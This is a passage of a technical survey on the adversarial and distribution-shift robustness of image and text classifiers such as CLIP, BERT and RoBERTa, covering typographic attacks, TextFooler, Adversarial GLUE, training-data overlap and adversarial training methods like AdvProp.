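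Using perturbations made for a ResNet-152 also favours CLIP, which lost 7.6 points while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 28.2. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that attacks transfer between models that rely on similar fragile patterns. CLIP was trained on different data and for a different task, so its fragile patterns may differ from a ResNet's, but attacks aimed at CLIP itself show that it has many.

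CLIP's weakness under SPSA on ImageNet could come from its image encoder or from the zero-shot classifier that the user builds. Training an ordinary network on ImageNet widens the gaps between the 1,000 classes. The zero-shot classifier has had no such training, so the correct class may lead its closest rival by only a small margin. Replacing it with a linear layer fitted to ImageNet and repeating the attack would help to separate these explanations, because the encoder would stay the same. CLIP and the ordinary networks also had different training data, which makes any direct comparison hard to interpret.

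Sensitivity to noise may also play a part. CLIP's ResNet-50 is 19.6% accurate on images with Gaussian noise, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary ResNet-50. By Ford and colleagues' reasoning, more errors under noise should mean that the nearest misclassified image is closer to the original. Averaged over all the types of corruption in ImageNet-C, the two networks score 26.7% and 39.2%. Wang, Jia and colleagues interpret such results as a failure of robustness, but much of the difference comes from CLIP's lower ordinary accuracy. SqueezeNet, a small standard network with 58.2% ordinary accuracy in Taori and colleagues' testbed, averages only 20.2% on corrupted images. CLIP is fairly robust to corruption compared with SqueezeNet, but its accuracy still collapses under attack.

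The evidence therefore shows that CLIP's robustness to natural shift did not come with adversarial robustness, but not that CLIP is unusually easy to attack. On the conflict view, image-text models might fail sooner under attack than standard ones. The SPSA results on ImageNet are compatible with that, but the reversal on CIFAR-10 and the difference in ordinary accuracy leave the question open.

A budget of 8/255 is also large for an undefended model. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked undefended CLIP using 10-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness step, as a baseline for a defence that alters images at test time. Accuracy fell from 59.7% to 1.15% on ImageNet. Average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to 2.7%, and to 0.09% at 4/255. At 1/255, accuracy was highest on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, at 14.7%, and was only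 0.02% on a set of car models. Classes that look alike probably have closer boundaries between them. Xing and colleagues did not attack a standard classifier, so their results don't show whether CLIP fails at smaller budgets than other models.

The CLIP models in RoZ date from 2021, and Xing and colleagues' 2025 tests confirm the result for CLIP with a much smaller budget. Neither evaluation covers newer image-text encoders, such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder (both 2025), or chat models that accept images. More data and better accuracy alone give little reason to expect these models to resist attack, since CLIP was trained on far more data than an ordinary ImageNet network and was no more resistant. But newer encoders differ from CLIP in training methods as well as size, so their robust accuracy needs to be measured separately.

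### Words written on the picture

CLIP also has a weakness that ordinary classifiers mostly lack. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described typographic attacks, in which an attacker adds a misleading word to a picture. If the attacker writes "boathouse" on a photograph of a bald eagle, CLIP may label the image a boathouse.

Wang, Jia and colleagues built two test sets from this idea. For each image in the ImageNet validation set, they picked a wrong class at random and printed its name at eight fixed places on the image. For CIFAR-10 they used four places because the images are small. The attack succeeds if the model predicts the printed class.

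| Model | ImageNet with words: accuracy | Attack success | CIFAR-10 with words: accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 0.03 | 13.9 | 8.2 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 22.6 | 40.4 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| Ordinary ViT-B/32 | 75.0 | 0.02 | 65.1 | 3.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 45.1 | 13.1 | 17.1 | 77.5 |

The success rates show that the two kinds of network fail for different reasons. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only 13.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but it chooses the printed class just 8.2% of the time, less often than if it picked at random from the nine wrong classes. The letters cause errors by covering much of a tiny picture, and their meaning has no effect. CLIP's ResNet-50 responds to the meaning and chooses the printed class almost every time.

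Wang, Jia and colleagues report an average difference of 34.7 points between CLIP and the standard models on these two sets, though the four matched pairs in their results average 37.5. This is the gap between models, not a drop from clean accuracy, and part of it exists before any words are added. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the standard ResNet-50 is already 16.3 points more accurate than CLIP's. Printing the words lowers the standard network's accuracy by 7.5 points and CLIP's by 37.2.

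The vulnerability comes from the training task. Text inside a web image often repeats part of the caption, so an encoder that recognises written words can match images with captions more accurately, and it learns to respond to an object's name much as it responds to the object. The attack succeeds on 25.1% of the ImageNet pictures with CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 13.1% with ViT-B/32, possibly because ViT-B/16 divides images into smaller patches, which may make the letters easier to recognise. Among CLIP's ResNets, the success rate is highest for the largest, at 50.2%, but it does not rise steadily with size, since it is 40.4% for ResNet-50 and 37.8% for the larger ResNet-101.

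The printed word in a typographic attack works like the background in the example of cows and camels. On the web, a written name is a large and fairly reliable cue to what an image shows, and printing a false one breaks that correlation. The word is large, visible and chosen without any search against the model, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. Typographic attacks therefore reveal little about the faint patterns that PGD exploits. A defence against PGD probably wouldn't stop them, because a network that resists changes of a few brightness steps can still use clearly visible letters.

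### Does the robustness come from language or from data?

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in the size and kind of its training data, its use of captions, its contrastive loss, and the way its classifier is built from class names. Any of these might explain its robustness to natural shift. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Taori and colleagues had already found that training on fewer images of the same kind changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so they could rule out size alone.

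To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and this text with CLIP's loss, and another on the same images with class labels. On most natural shifts, both networks followed the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Including language in training is therefore not enough on its own to make a model more robust.

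A second experiment kept the varied images and removed most of the language. It used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this collection have positive effective robustness. Fang and colleagues started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching differently edited copies of the same picture. They then labeled 11% of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained the network on those images as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

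Contrastive training on ImageNet images without captions also gave little or no effective robustness, so the loss is an unlikely cause.

Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variants of the class-name sentences on a trained CLIP model. Some variants raised ρ, but only by making the model less accurate. Guessing at random on some of the images has the same effect. On the invented line from the start of this report, a standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy has 68.7% accuracy under the shift. If it guesses on half the images, its ordinary accuracy falls to about 40% and its accuracy under the shift to about 34.4%. The line predicts 26.8% under the shift for a model with 40% ordinary accuracy, so ρ rises from 0 to 7.6 points even though both accuracies fell.

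The same check is useful for CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2. If random guesses replaced enough of the ordinary ResNet-50's predictions to lower its ImageNet accuracy to 59.9%, it would score about 49.3% on ImageNetV2. CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 52.6%, so its advantage by this stricter standard is about 3 points instead of 6. The comparison between the large CLIP model and ResNet-101 doesn't need this check, because their ImageNet accuracy is equal.

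Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly because they let researchers collect varied images without labelling them. Their experiments support this well for small models, but extending it to large ones takes some extrapolation. The networks they trained on captioned ImageNet photographs and on YFCC-15M reach less than 40% accuracy with natural captions, about half that of OpenAI's best model. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes it as an open question which difference makes CLIP robust.

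If the data explanation is right, it also suggests why CLIP remains easy to attack. When the training photographs show cows in many places, grass predicts "cow" less reliably, so training gives the background less weight. The texture of the coat, even when faint, predicts the animal everywhere. The network therefore keeps using it even when the photographs are more varied, and an attacker can still reverse it. Fang and colleagues did not attack their models, so their experiments don't test this part of the explanation.

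### Were the test images already in the training data?

One objection to the data explanation is that training data drawn from much of the web probably includes many sketches and paintings, and perhaps some of the test images. If so, ImageNet-Sketch would be a distribution shift for an ImageNet network but not for CLIP, and the comparison would show familiarity with such images rather than robustness.

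CLIP's results on handwritten digits give the objection some support. Radford and colleagues found that their best model gets only 88% accuracy on MNIST, less than a linear classifier on raw pixels. They also found almost no images like MNIST digits in the training data. CLIP evidently does much worse on some kinds of images that its training data lack.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a public web collection that other groups use to train CLIP models, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images. The ImageNet training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, classifying about 35% correctly when the collection had nothing similar and up to 69% when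 it contained a near copy.

Radford and colleagues looked for test images duplicated in OpenAI's training data for CLIP. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Wang, Jia and colleagues object that this analysis assumes the overlapping images are like the rest of the test set. They removed test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a public collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized-ImageNet, and they conclude that overlap may explain at least part of CLIP's natural robustness.

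This is weak evidence for that conclusion. Images with close matches on the web may be typical, easy pictures, in which case removing them would lower any model's accuracy. ImageNetV2 is also the natural test set on which CLIP gains least, so an effect there can't explain the large gains on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R.

Removing images from the training data is a better test, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this:

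1. Remove duplicates from LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million images, and add the ImageNet training images with simple captions.
2. For each test image, find the most similar ImageNet training image, using the similarity of the vectors from a trained CLIP image encoder.
3. Delete every LAION image that is even more similar to that test image.
4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

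After this deletion, the training data are no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, the procedure deleted 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The new model's ordinary accuracy is 68.3%, at which the trend line for networks trained on ImageNet predicts roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The deleted images therefore account for about 5 of the 36 points by which the original model exceeded that prediction. Deleting the images similar to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that set from 72.9% to 69.5%.

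The effect was even smaller on photographs. Accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 44.0% to 43.7%, less than it varied between training runs that deleted images resembling other test sets. Even before any deletions, LAION was hardly more similar to ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A than the ImageNet training set was. Near copies of the test images therefore probably don't explain CLIP's gains on ObjectNet, though LAION is only a stand-in for CLIP's training set, which OpenAI has not released.

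Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed sketches that closely resembled a test image, but sketches of other objects stayed in the training data. A model trained on the remaining data may have learned what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from drawings of cats, and combined the two. That takes more than remembering a near copy, but it doesn't show that the model can handle a style it has never seen. Testing that would require removing every sketch from the training data, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a sketch, since tattoos and small drawings on objects in photographs might count. So CLIP's results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R show how well a model handles styles that appear in its training data, but how well it would handle an entirely new style is still unknown.

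## Pretrained text classifiers on new domains and under attack

Engineers used to train text classifiers mainly on labelled examples of the task. Since about 2018, they have usually taken a pretrained model such as Google's BERT, which learned to predict hidden words in general text, and fine-tuned it on those examples. This change resembles the step from ordinary image networks to CLIP. Researchers soon found that pretrained classifiers cope well with text from a new source, but that their accuracy collapses when a few words are swapped. These findings seem to repeat the CLIP result, but they come mostly from different models and data. Closer comparisons suggest that pretraining also helps a little under attack.

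### Reviews from a different source

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared thirteen kinds of model by training each on text from one source and testing it on text from another. One pair of sources was SST-2, which has short film reviews by experts, and IMDb, which has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. They also split restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product, and MNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset, by genre. In NLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are natural shifts because nobody edited the texts to make them harder.

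The simplest of the older models is a bag of words, which ignores word order. The others start from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. These models average the lists or combine them with an LSTM, which processes the words in order, or a convolutional network, which processes short runs of words. Word2vec and GloVe are two sets of embeddings, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT pretrained on more text. The table gives percent accuracies, and each arrow points from the training source to the test source.

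| Model | SST-2 → SST-2 | SST-2 → IMDb | IMDb → IMDb | IMDb → SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

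On the other kind of review, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 26.3 points for the older models and by 2.8 to 5.3 points for BERT and RoBERTa.

Among the models trained on IMDb, BERT Base can be compared fairly with the two GloVe networks because it is less than a point more accurate than either on IMDb. It beats both by more than 7 points on SST-2, so its effective robustness is clearly positive. The result is less clear for models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. A logit line fitted to the seven older models gives an effective robustness on IMDb of +1.8 points for BERT Base, +0.6 for BERT Large and +2.5 for RoBERTa. All three are more accurate on SST-2 than any of the older models, so these values depend on extending the line well beyond its data.

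Other shifts were too mild to reveal much difference between the models. Between cuisines, accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points for the bag of words, 1.3 for the GloVe LSTM and 0.8 for BERT Base. A BERT Base trained on telephone conversations from MNLI scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. BERT Base performed poorly on more distant pairs, such as reviews of baby clothes and reviews of music.

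Larger models did not lose less accuracy on a new domain. BERT Large lost 5.3 points and BERT Base 4.4 when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, and both lost 4.3 when the datasets were swapped. RoBERTa lost less than BERT Large in both directions, and Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues link this to its larger and more varied pretraining data. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and GloVe from about 840 billion.

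Later work shows that the kind of shift matters for text too. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned and tested 19 models on commonly used pairs of training and test sets. For 14 pairs, at least one model was over 90% accurate on the ordinary test set and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted one. Sentiment classifiers were especially robust. NLI models still failed on many challenge sets, which researchers design to expose particular weaknesses. In the last round of one such set, ANLI, people wrote sentences to fool the models of the time. The best model scored 49.6% on that round, 42.5 points below its accuracy on the ordinary test set. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, found that pretrained models were less robust than older ones after exposure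 to noisy data.

### How TextFooler chooses its words

An attacker can't add a faint perturbation to a sentence, so most attacks on text replace words. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's output scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct label's score falls. This is the word's importance. If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in the new label's score.
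2. Rank the words by importance and skip function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, list up to 50 replacements whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original. (These embeddings come from a method that pushes synonyms together and antonyms apart.)
4. Discard replacements that are a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and use a separate network to measure how similar the new sentence is to the old one. Discard candidates below a set threshold.
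6. If any candidate flips the label, choose the one that gives the most similar sentence and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and move on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier gives "a gripping and funny film" a 95% probability of being positive. The probability falls to 60% without "gripping" and to 80% without "funny", so their importances are 0.35 and 0.15 and the attack starts with "gripping". If the best replacement, "absorbing", lowers the probability only to 70%, the attack keeps it and tries synonyms for "funny".

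In one example from Jin and colleagues, the attack flipped an LSTM's label for a film review by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

### BERT before and after the attack

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each dataset. In the table, each arrow points from accuracy before the attack to accuracy after it.

| Data | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT Base | Words changed for BERT |
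|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 6.1% |
| MR, short film reviews | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 16.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 13.9% |
| AG News topics | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 22.0% |
| Fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 11.7% |

Under attack, BERT's accuracy drops sharply on every dataset. On film reviews it falls far below 50%. A classifier that labeled every review positive would score 50% under any attack.

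BERT still does better under attack than the older networks. It keeps 2.9 to 13.3 points more accuracy than the LSTM, and the attack has to change a larger share of the words. BERT Base also beat the GloVe LSTM by more than 7 points on reviews from SST-2, so on IMDb pretraining goes with better robustness to both attacks and domain shift. The one-cause view predicts this pattern, which the image results did not show. One possible reason is that synonym attacks often substitute a rarer word, and a model pretrained on a large amount of general text is more likely to represent that word's meaning correctly. This would also help in a new domain.

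BERT's advantage disappears on SNLI, an NLI dataset based on image captions, where BERT keeps 4.0% accuracy and an older network called ESIM keeps 5.1%. TextFooler is a greedy search that never revises an earlier replacement, so a better search might reduce BERT's lead on the other datasets.

As with images, how the changes are chosen matters more than how much is changed. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random instead of by importance, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3% instead of 11.5%. The errors are also fairly specific to each model. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the altered IMDb reviews that the LSTM had misclassified.

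### Adversarial GLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is a fixed set of attacked sentences that lets researchers compare models on the same examples. The sentences come from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks cover sentiment, duplicate questions and three kinds of inference. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran automatic attacks, including TextFooler, against a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas, and kept a sentence only if all three misclassified it. They discarded word-level attacks that had changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each sentence, and at least four had to agree on the original label. The final test set of 4,978 examples also includes sentences with distracting additions and sentences that people wrote to be difficult.

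| Model | GLUE | Adversarial GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA Large | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa Large | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 Large | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa Large | 92.7 | 60.9 |

ELECTRA has the highest ordinary score but the second-lowest score under attack, so ordinary accuracy alone does not explain the ranking under attack. RoBERTa scores 16.5 points higher than BERT Large under attack, and it also lost less than BERT on new film reviews. Training methods designed to resist attack helped little, and the best of them raised RoBERTa's score under attack to 53.7.

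These scores differ from robust accuracies for images because nobody searched for examples that fool the models in the table. They can therefore overstate how well those models would resist an attack aimed at them. RoBERTa Large classifies 50% to 60% of the word-level examples correctly, depending on the attack, although every one of them fooled another RoBERTa that differed at least in its random seed. The selection of examples also lowers the scores, as in ImageNet-A, because the set includes only altered sentences that all three original models got wrong.

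The average also mixes different problems. DeBERTa scores 75% on sentences with typos but 23% on the examples from ANLI, which are new, difficult sentences rather than small edits of ones a model had classified correctly.

### Both kinds of robustness on the same models

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, measured both kinds of robustness on the same classifiers. For NLI, they trained RoBERTa in five ways: on SNLI alone, on SNLI plus MNLI, on SNLI plus randomly edited copies of its sentences, on SNLI with a debiasing method that teaches the model to discount known shortcuts, and on only the 10% of SNLI examples that simple classifiers found hardest. They removed the other 90% on the theory that easy examples contain the most shortcuts.

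| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Challenge sets | Altered inputs | Queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 53.6 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 54.4 |
| Edited copies added | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 55.1 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 54.8 |
| Filtered SNLI | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 51.1 |

Gokhale and colleagues conclude that more data typically helps with both kinds of robustness and that filtering seriously harms adversarial robustness. The first three methods improve every measure except ordinary accuracy. But the gains on altered inputs are less than half a point, and the attack needs at most 3% more queries.

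Gokhale and colleagues produced the altered inputs with six fixed kinds of edit, such as swapping characters or substituting synonyms, without searching for the edits that would fool each model. That column is therefore closer to ImageNet-C than to PGD, and doesn't measure resistance to attack. Only the last column involves a search against the model, and it shows how many attempts an attack needs rather than how much accuracy remains.

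The filtered model scores 64.3% on altered inputs, 15 points below the model trained on all of SNLI. This gap reflects lower ordinary accuracy rather than lower robustness, because the filtered model scores only 62.6% on unaltered inputs, so the edits did not reduce its accuracy.

Results for the individual edits fit the view that robustness depends on the type of shift. Adding edited copies to the training data raised accuracy from 77.0% to 80.2% on one type of synonym substitution but lowered it from 81.3% to 77.7% on swapped characters.

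The shifted NLI sets are challenge sets, not new domains in the way that a different kind of review would be. The filtered model's gain comes mainly from a set that tests whether a model assumes that sentences with the same words mean the same thing. Gokhale and colleagues tested real new domains, though for question answering rather than classification. Training on several sources raised accuracy by 9.8 points on new domains but by only 1.4 on questions altered by an attack, about the same as the 1.3-point rise in ordinary accuracy. However, the attack needed 12% more queries, so the more varied data may have made the model slightly harder to fool.

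They also report that accuracy under shift and accuracy under attack are positively correlated, based on images of handwritten digits and networks trained on 10% to 100% of the data. More training data improves both, so this correlation, like the one in RobustBench, is not evidence that one kind of robustness transfers to the other.

### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

An attack on a text classifier exposes an error only if the altered text should keep its original label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic" to "sappy" in one positive review. A classifier that labels the altered review negative is arguably correct.

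In one evaluation, people rated from 1 to 5 whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a passage. The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". For half of the examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Jin and colleagues' own tests had been more favourable. Their judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time for short film reviews and 85% of the time for SNLI. These results are compatible, because a review's meaning can change somewhat while the review remains clearly negative, and only the label matters for judging a classifier's errors.

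The annotators for Adversarial GLUE were stricter. Wang, Xu and colleagues' breakdown does not support their statement that around 90% of attacked sentences either change the meaning or mislead people. Between 60% and 80% of the sentences failed automatic checks because they didn't fool all three models or changed too many words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. If both percentages are of all the sentences the annotators saw, 30% to 50% of those were valid.

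Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler to test how much of BERT's fragility remains when word swaps must preserve meaning and grammar. They used human ratings to set minimum similarities of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. With these limits, people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. The success rate is the share of correctly classified examples for which the attack finds a change that causes an error, and the last two columns convert it into BERT's accuracy after the attack.

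| Data | Success, TextFooler | Success, strict version | Accuracy, TextFooler | Accuracy, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 78.3 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 76.9 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 91.9 |

Some fragility remains, though it is much smaller. In one case, changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's label for a sentence that told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. The edit makes the grammar a little worse, but no reader would think the reviewer now liked the film.

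When Morris and colleagues removed the word-similarity threshold from the strict attack, its success rate rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points on every dataset, so bad grammar was not what made the original attack so successful. The threshold probably excludes some good synonyms along with most of the bad ones, so the strict attack may miss classifier errors caused by substitutions a person would accept. It also tries only synonyms, and full paraphrases might expose more errors. Gupta and colleagues likewise conclude that published success rates exaggerate how well text attacks work, but add that these attacks are too shallow a test of robustness.

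### Why text has no equivalent of 4/255

A single pixel budget, such as 4/255, can work for every image, but text has no equivalent limit on edit size. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning of a review, even though changing one word is about the smallest edit a word-level attacker can make. A paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning.

Other measures of distance have similar problems. If distance is the number of changed characters, "now" and "not" are only one change apart. Distance between embeddings works better, but words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings adjusted to separate antonyms. Even then, researchers have to choose a similarity threshold, which can change the attack's success rate from 85% to 14%.

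Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects whether a review is positive, but it can change the label in an inference task, because a sentence about a running kid implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running."

The search is also harder because words are discrete, so an attacker can't change text in small steps as PGD changes pixels. Replacing any 3 words in a 20-word sentence, with 50 candidates for each, gives about 142 million combinations. TextFooler tried an average of only 166 when it attacked BERT on short film reviews. Under the same constraints, a slower genetic search tested by Morris and colleagues raised success from 91.1% to 95.0% with the loose thresholds and from 10.6% to 12.0% with the strict ones. The definition of an acceptable change therefore affects the result far more than the quality of the search, and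 success rates from two papers are comparable only if the papers share that definition.

Adversarial attacks and natural shift are harder to tell apart in text than in images. Attackers use synonyms, typos and unusual phrasing, all of which can also appear in ordinary text from a new source, though rarely in the most damaging combination.

### Large language models as classifiers

Many people now classify text by prompting a large language model with a task description and a few labelled examples, which is called in-context learning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that most earlier tests of new domains had been too easy, and built a harder benchmark called BOSS from 20 datasets for five tasks. On ordinary test sets, classifiers fine-tuned with enough labelled data clearly beat the five large language models tested. On shifted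 data, the language models did better than the classifiers when they used in-context learning. CLIP's ResNet-50 had shown the same pattern on images.

However, BOSS tests robustness to both natural shift and adversarial examples. Its toxicity task includes AdvCivil, which *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) describes as an adversarial version of the comments in the ordinary test set. Its sentiment task includes DynaSent, and the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DynaSent's creators used adversarial methods to find examples that standard models might misclassify. A higher average on BOSS could therefore come from either kind of robustness. Separate scores for AdvCivil and the other toxicity sets would be more useful here because they would compare the two kinds on the same task and models.

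Model size seems to matter more for in-context learning than it did for fine-tuned BERT. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave InstructGPT models examples from one set of film reviews and tested them on another. The small models lost up to 36% of their accuracy, while the largest scored 92% and 93% on the new reviews. Each score comes from only 100 test examples, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

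It is often unclear whether a test set is new to a recent model. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) covers both kinds of robustness on the same models, but its researchers had to assume that their shifted datasets differed from the training data. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for language models, uses sentences from SST-2 in altered styles, for example with "do" changed to "doth". This shift is synthetic, and a model may have seen the original sentences and their labels during training because SST-2 has been public since 2013.

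Fixed sets of attacked sentences can also overstate the robustness of newer models. The word-level examples in Adversarial GLUE exploit errors that BERT and RoBERTa shared in 2021, and a language model from 2026 may classify them correctly only because it makes different errors. Measuring its adversarial robustness requires searching for edits that fool that model, with a stated rule for which edits are allowed.

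## Whether one model can have both

Some models are robust both to adversarial attacks and to the shift from photos to paintings and cartoons. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in ARES-Bench classifies about a third of images correctly under AutoAttack, and it is more accurate than the normally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, a test set that includes paintings and cartoons.

Adversarial robustness is harder to combine with accuracy on new photographs, because adversarial training leaves effective robustness (ρ) near zero there and lowers ordinary accuracy. A better architecture can make up for the loss. The adversarially trained large ConvNeXt scores 66.2% on ImageNetV2 and 17.7% on ObjectNet, about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50 (63.3% and 17.9%), and keeps 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary ConvNeXt does better still on new photographs. A model can therefore have some of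 both kinds of robustness, but making it resistant to attack lowers its accuracy, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce that loss.

### Adversarial images as extra training data

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained networks on adversarial images to make the networks more accurate on ordinary ones. They suspected that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy because of batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts each feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones. In an evenly mixed batch the layer subtracts 2, so neither kind of image is centred on zero.

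Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers:

1. Attack the network through the auxiliary layers to make an adversarial copy of every image in the batch, with a budget of 1/255 to 4/255.
2. Run the clean images through the main layers and the adversarial copies through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both kinds of image share.

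After training, the user discards the auxiliary layers. AdvProp improved every EfficientNet that Xie and colleagues tested, and the gains were largest on shifted images. A comparison between neighbouring sizes shows which of these gains come from better general accuracy:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5, ordinary | 83.7 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 62.3 |
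| EfficientNet-B5, AdvProp | 84.3 | 34.4 | 24.4 | 56.2 |
| EfficientNet-B6, ordinary | 84.2 | 34.5 | 20.9 | 60.6 |

The AdvProp B5 matches the ordinary B6 in accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-A. Any equally accurate classifier from this family would therefore bring the same 5-point gain on ImageNet-A. AdvProp does better than the B6 on stylised and corrupted images, which are also the shifts on which ordinary adversarial training helps.

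It is doubtful that AdvProp resists strong attacks. Taori and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 50% under attack for the mid-sized networks, but that figure is an average over four mild attacks. A network with 80% accuracy under the two weakest attacks and 20% under the other two would have the same average. Even the strongest of the four has half the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

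The auxiliary layers may well be more robust to attack, since all the adversarial training images passed through them. With these layers, EfficientNet-B7 is 83.3% accurate on clean images instead of 85.2%. Xie and colleagues did not test either version against attacks. To get both the higher clean accuracy and any added robustness, a user would have to know in advance which images an attacker had altered.

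### Larger changes with more structure

AdvProp doesn't carry over directly to Vision Transformers (ViTs), which have no batch normalisation. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the attack instead. A pixel attack with a large budget can destroy the object in the picture, whereas brightening the whole picture moves it just as far and leaves the object recognisable. Their attack, PyramidAT, therefore allows large changes only to whole blocks of the image:

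x′ = clip(x + Σ_s m_s · clip_ε(δ_s)).

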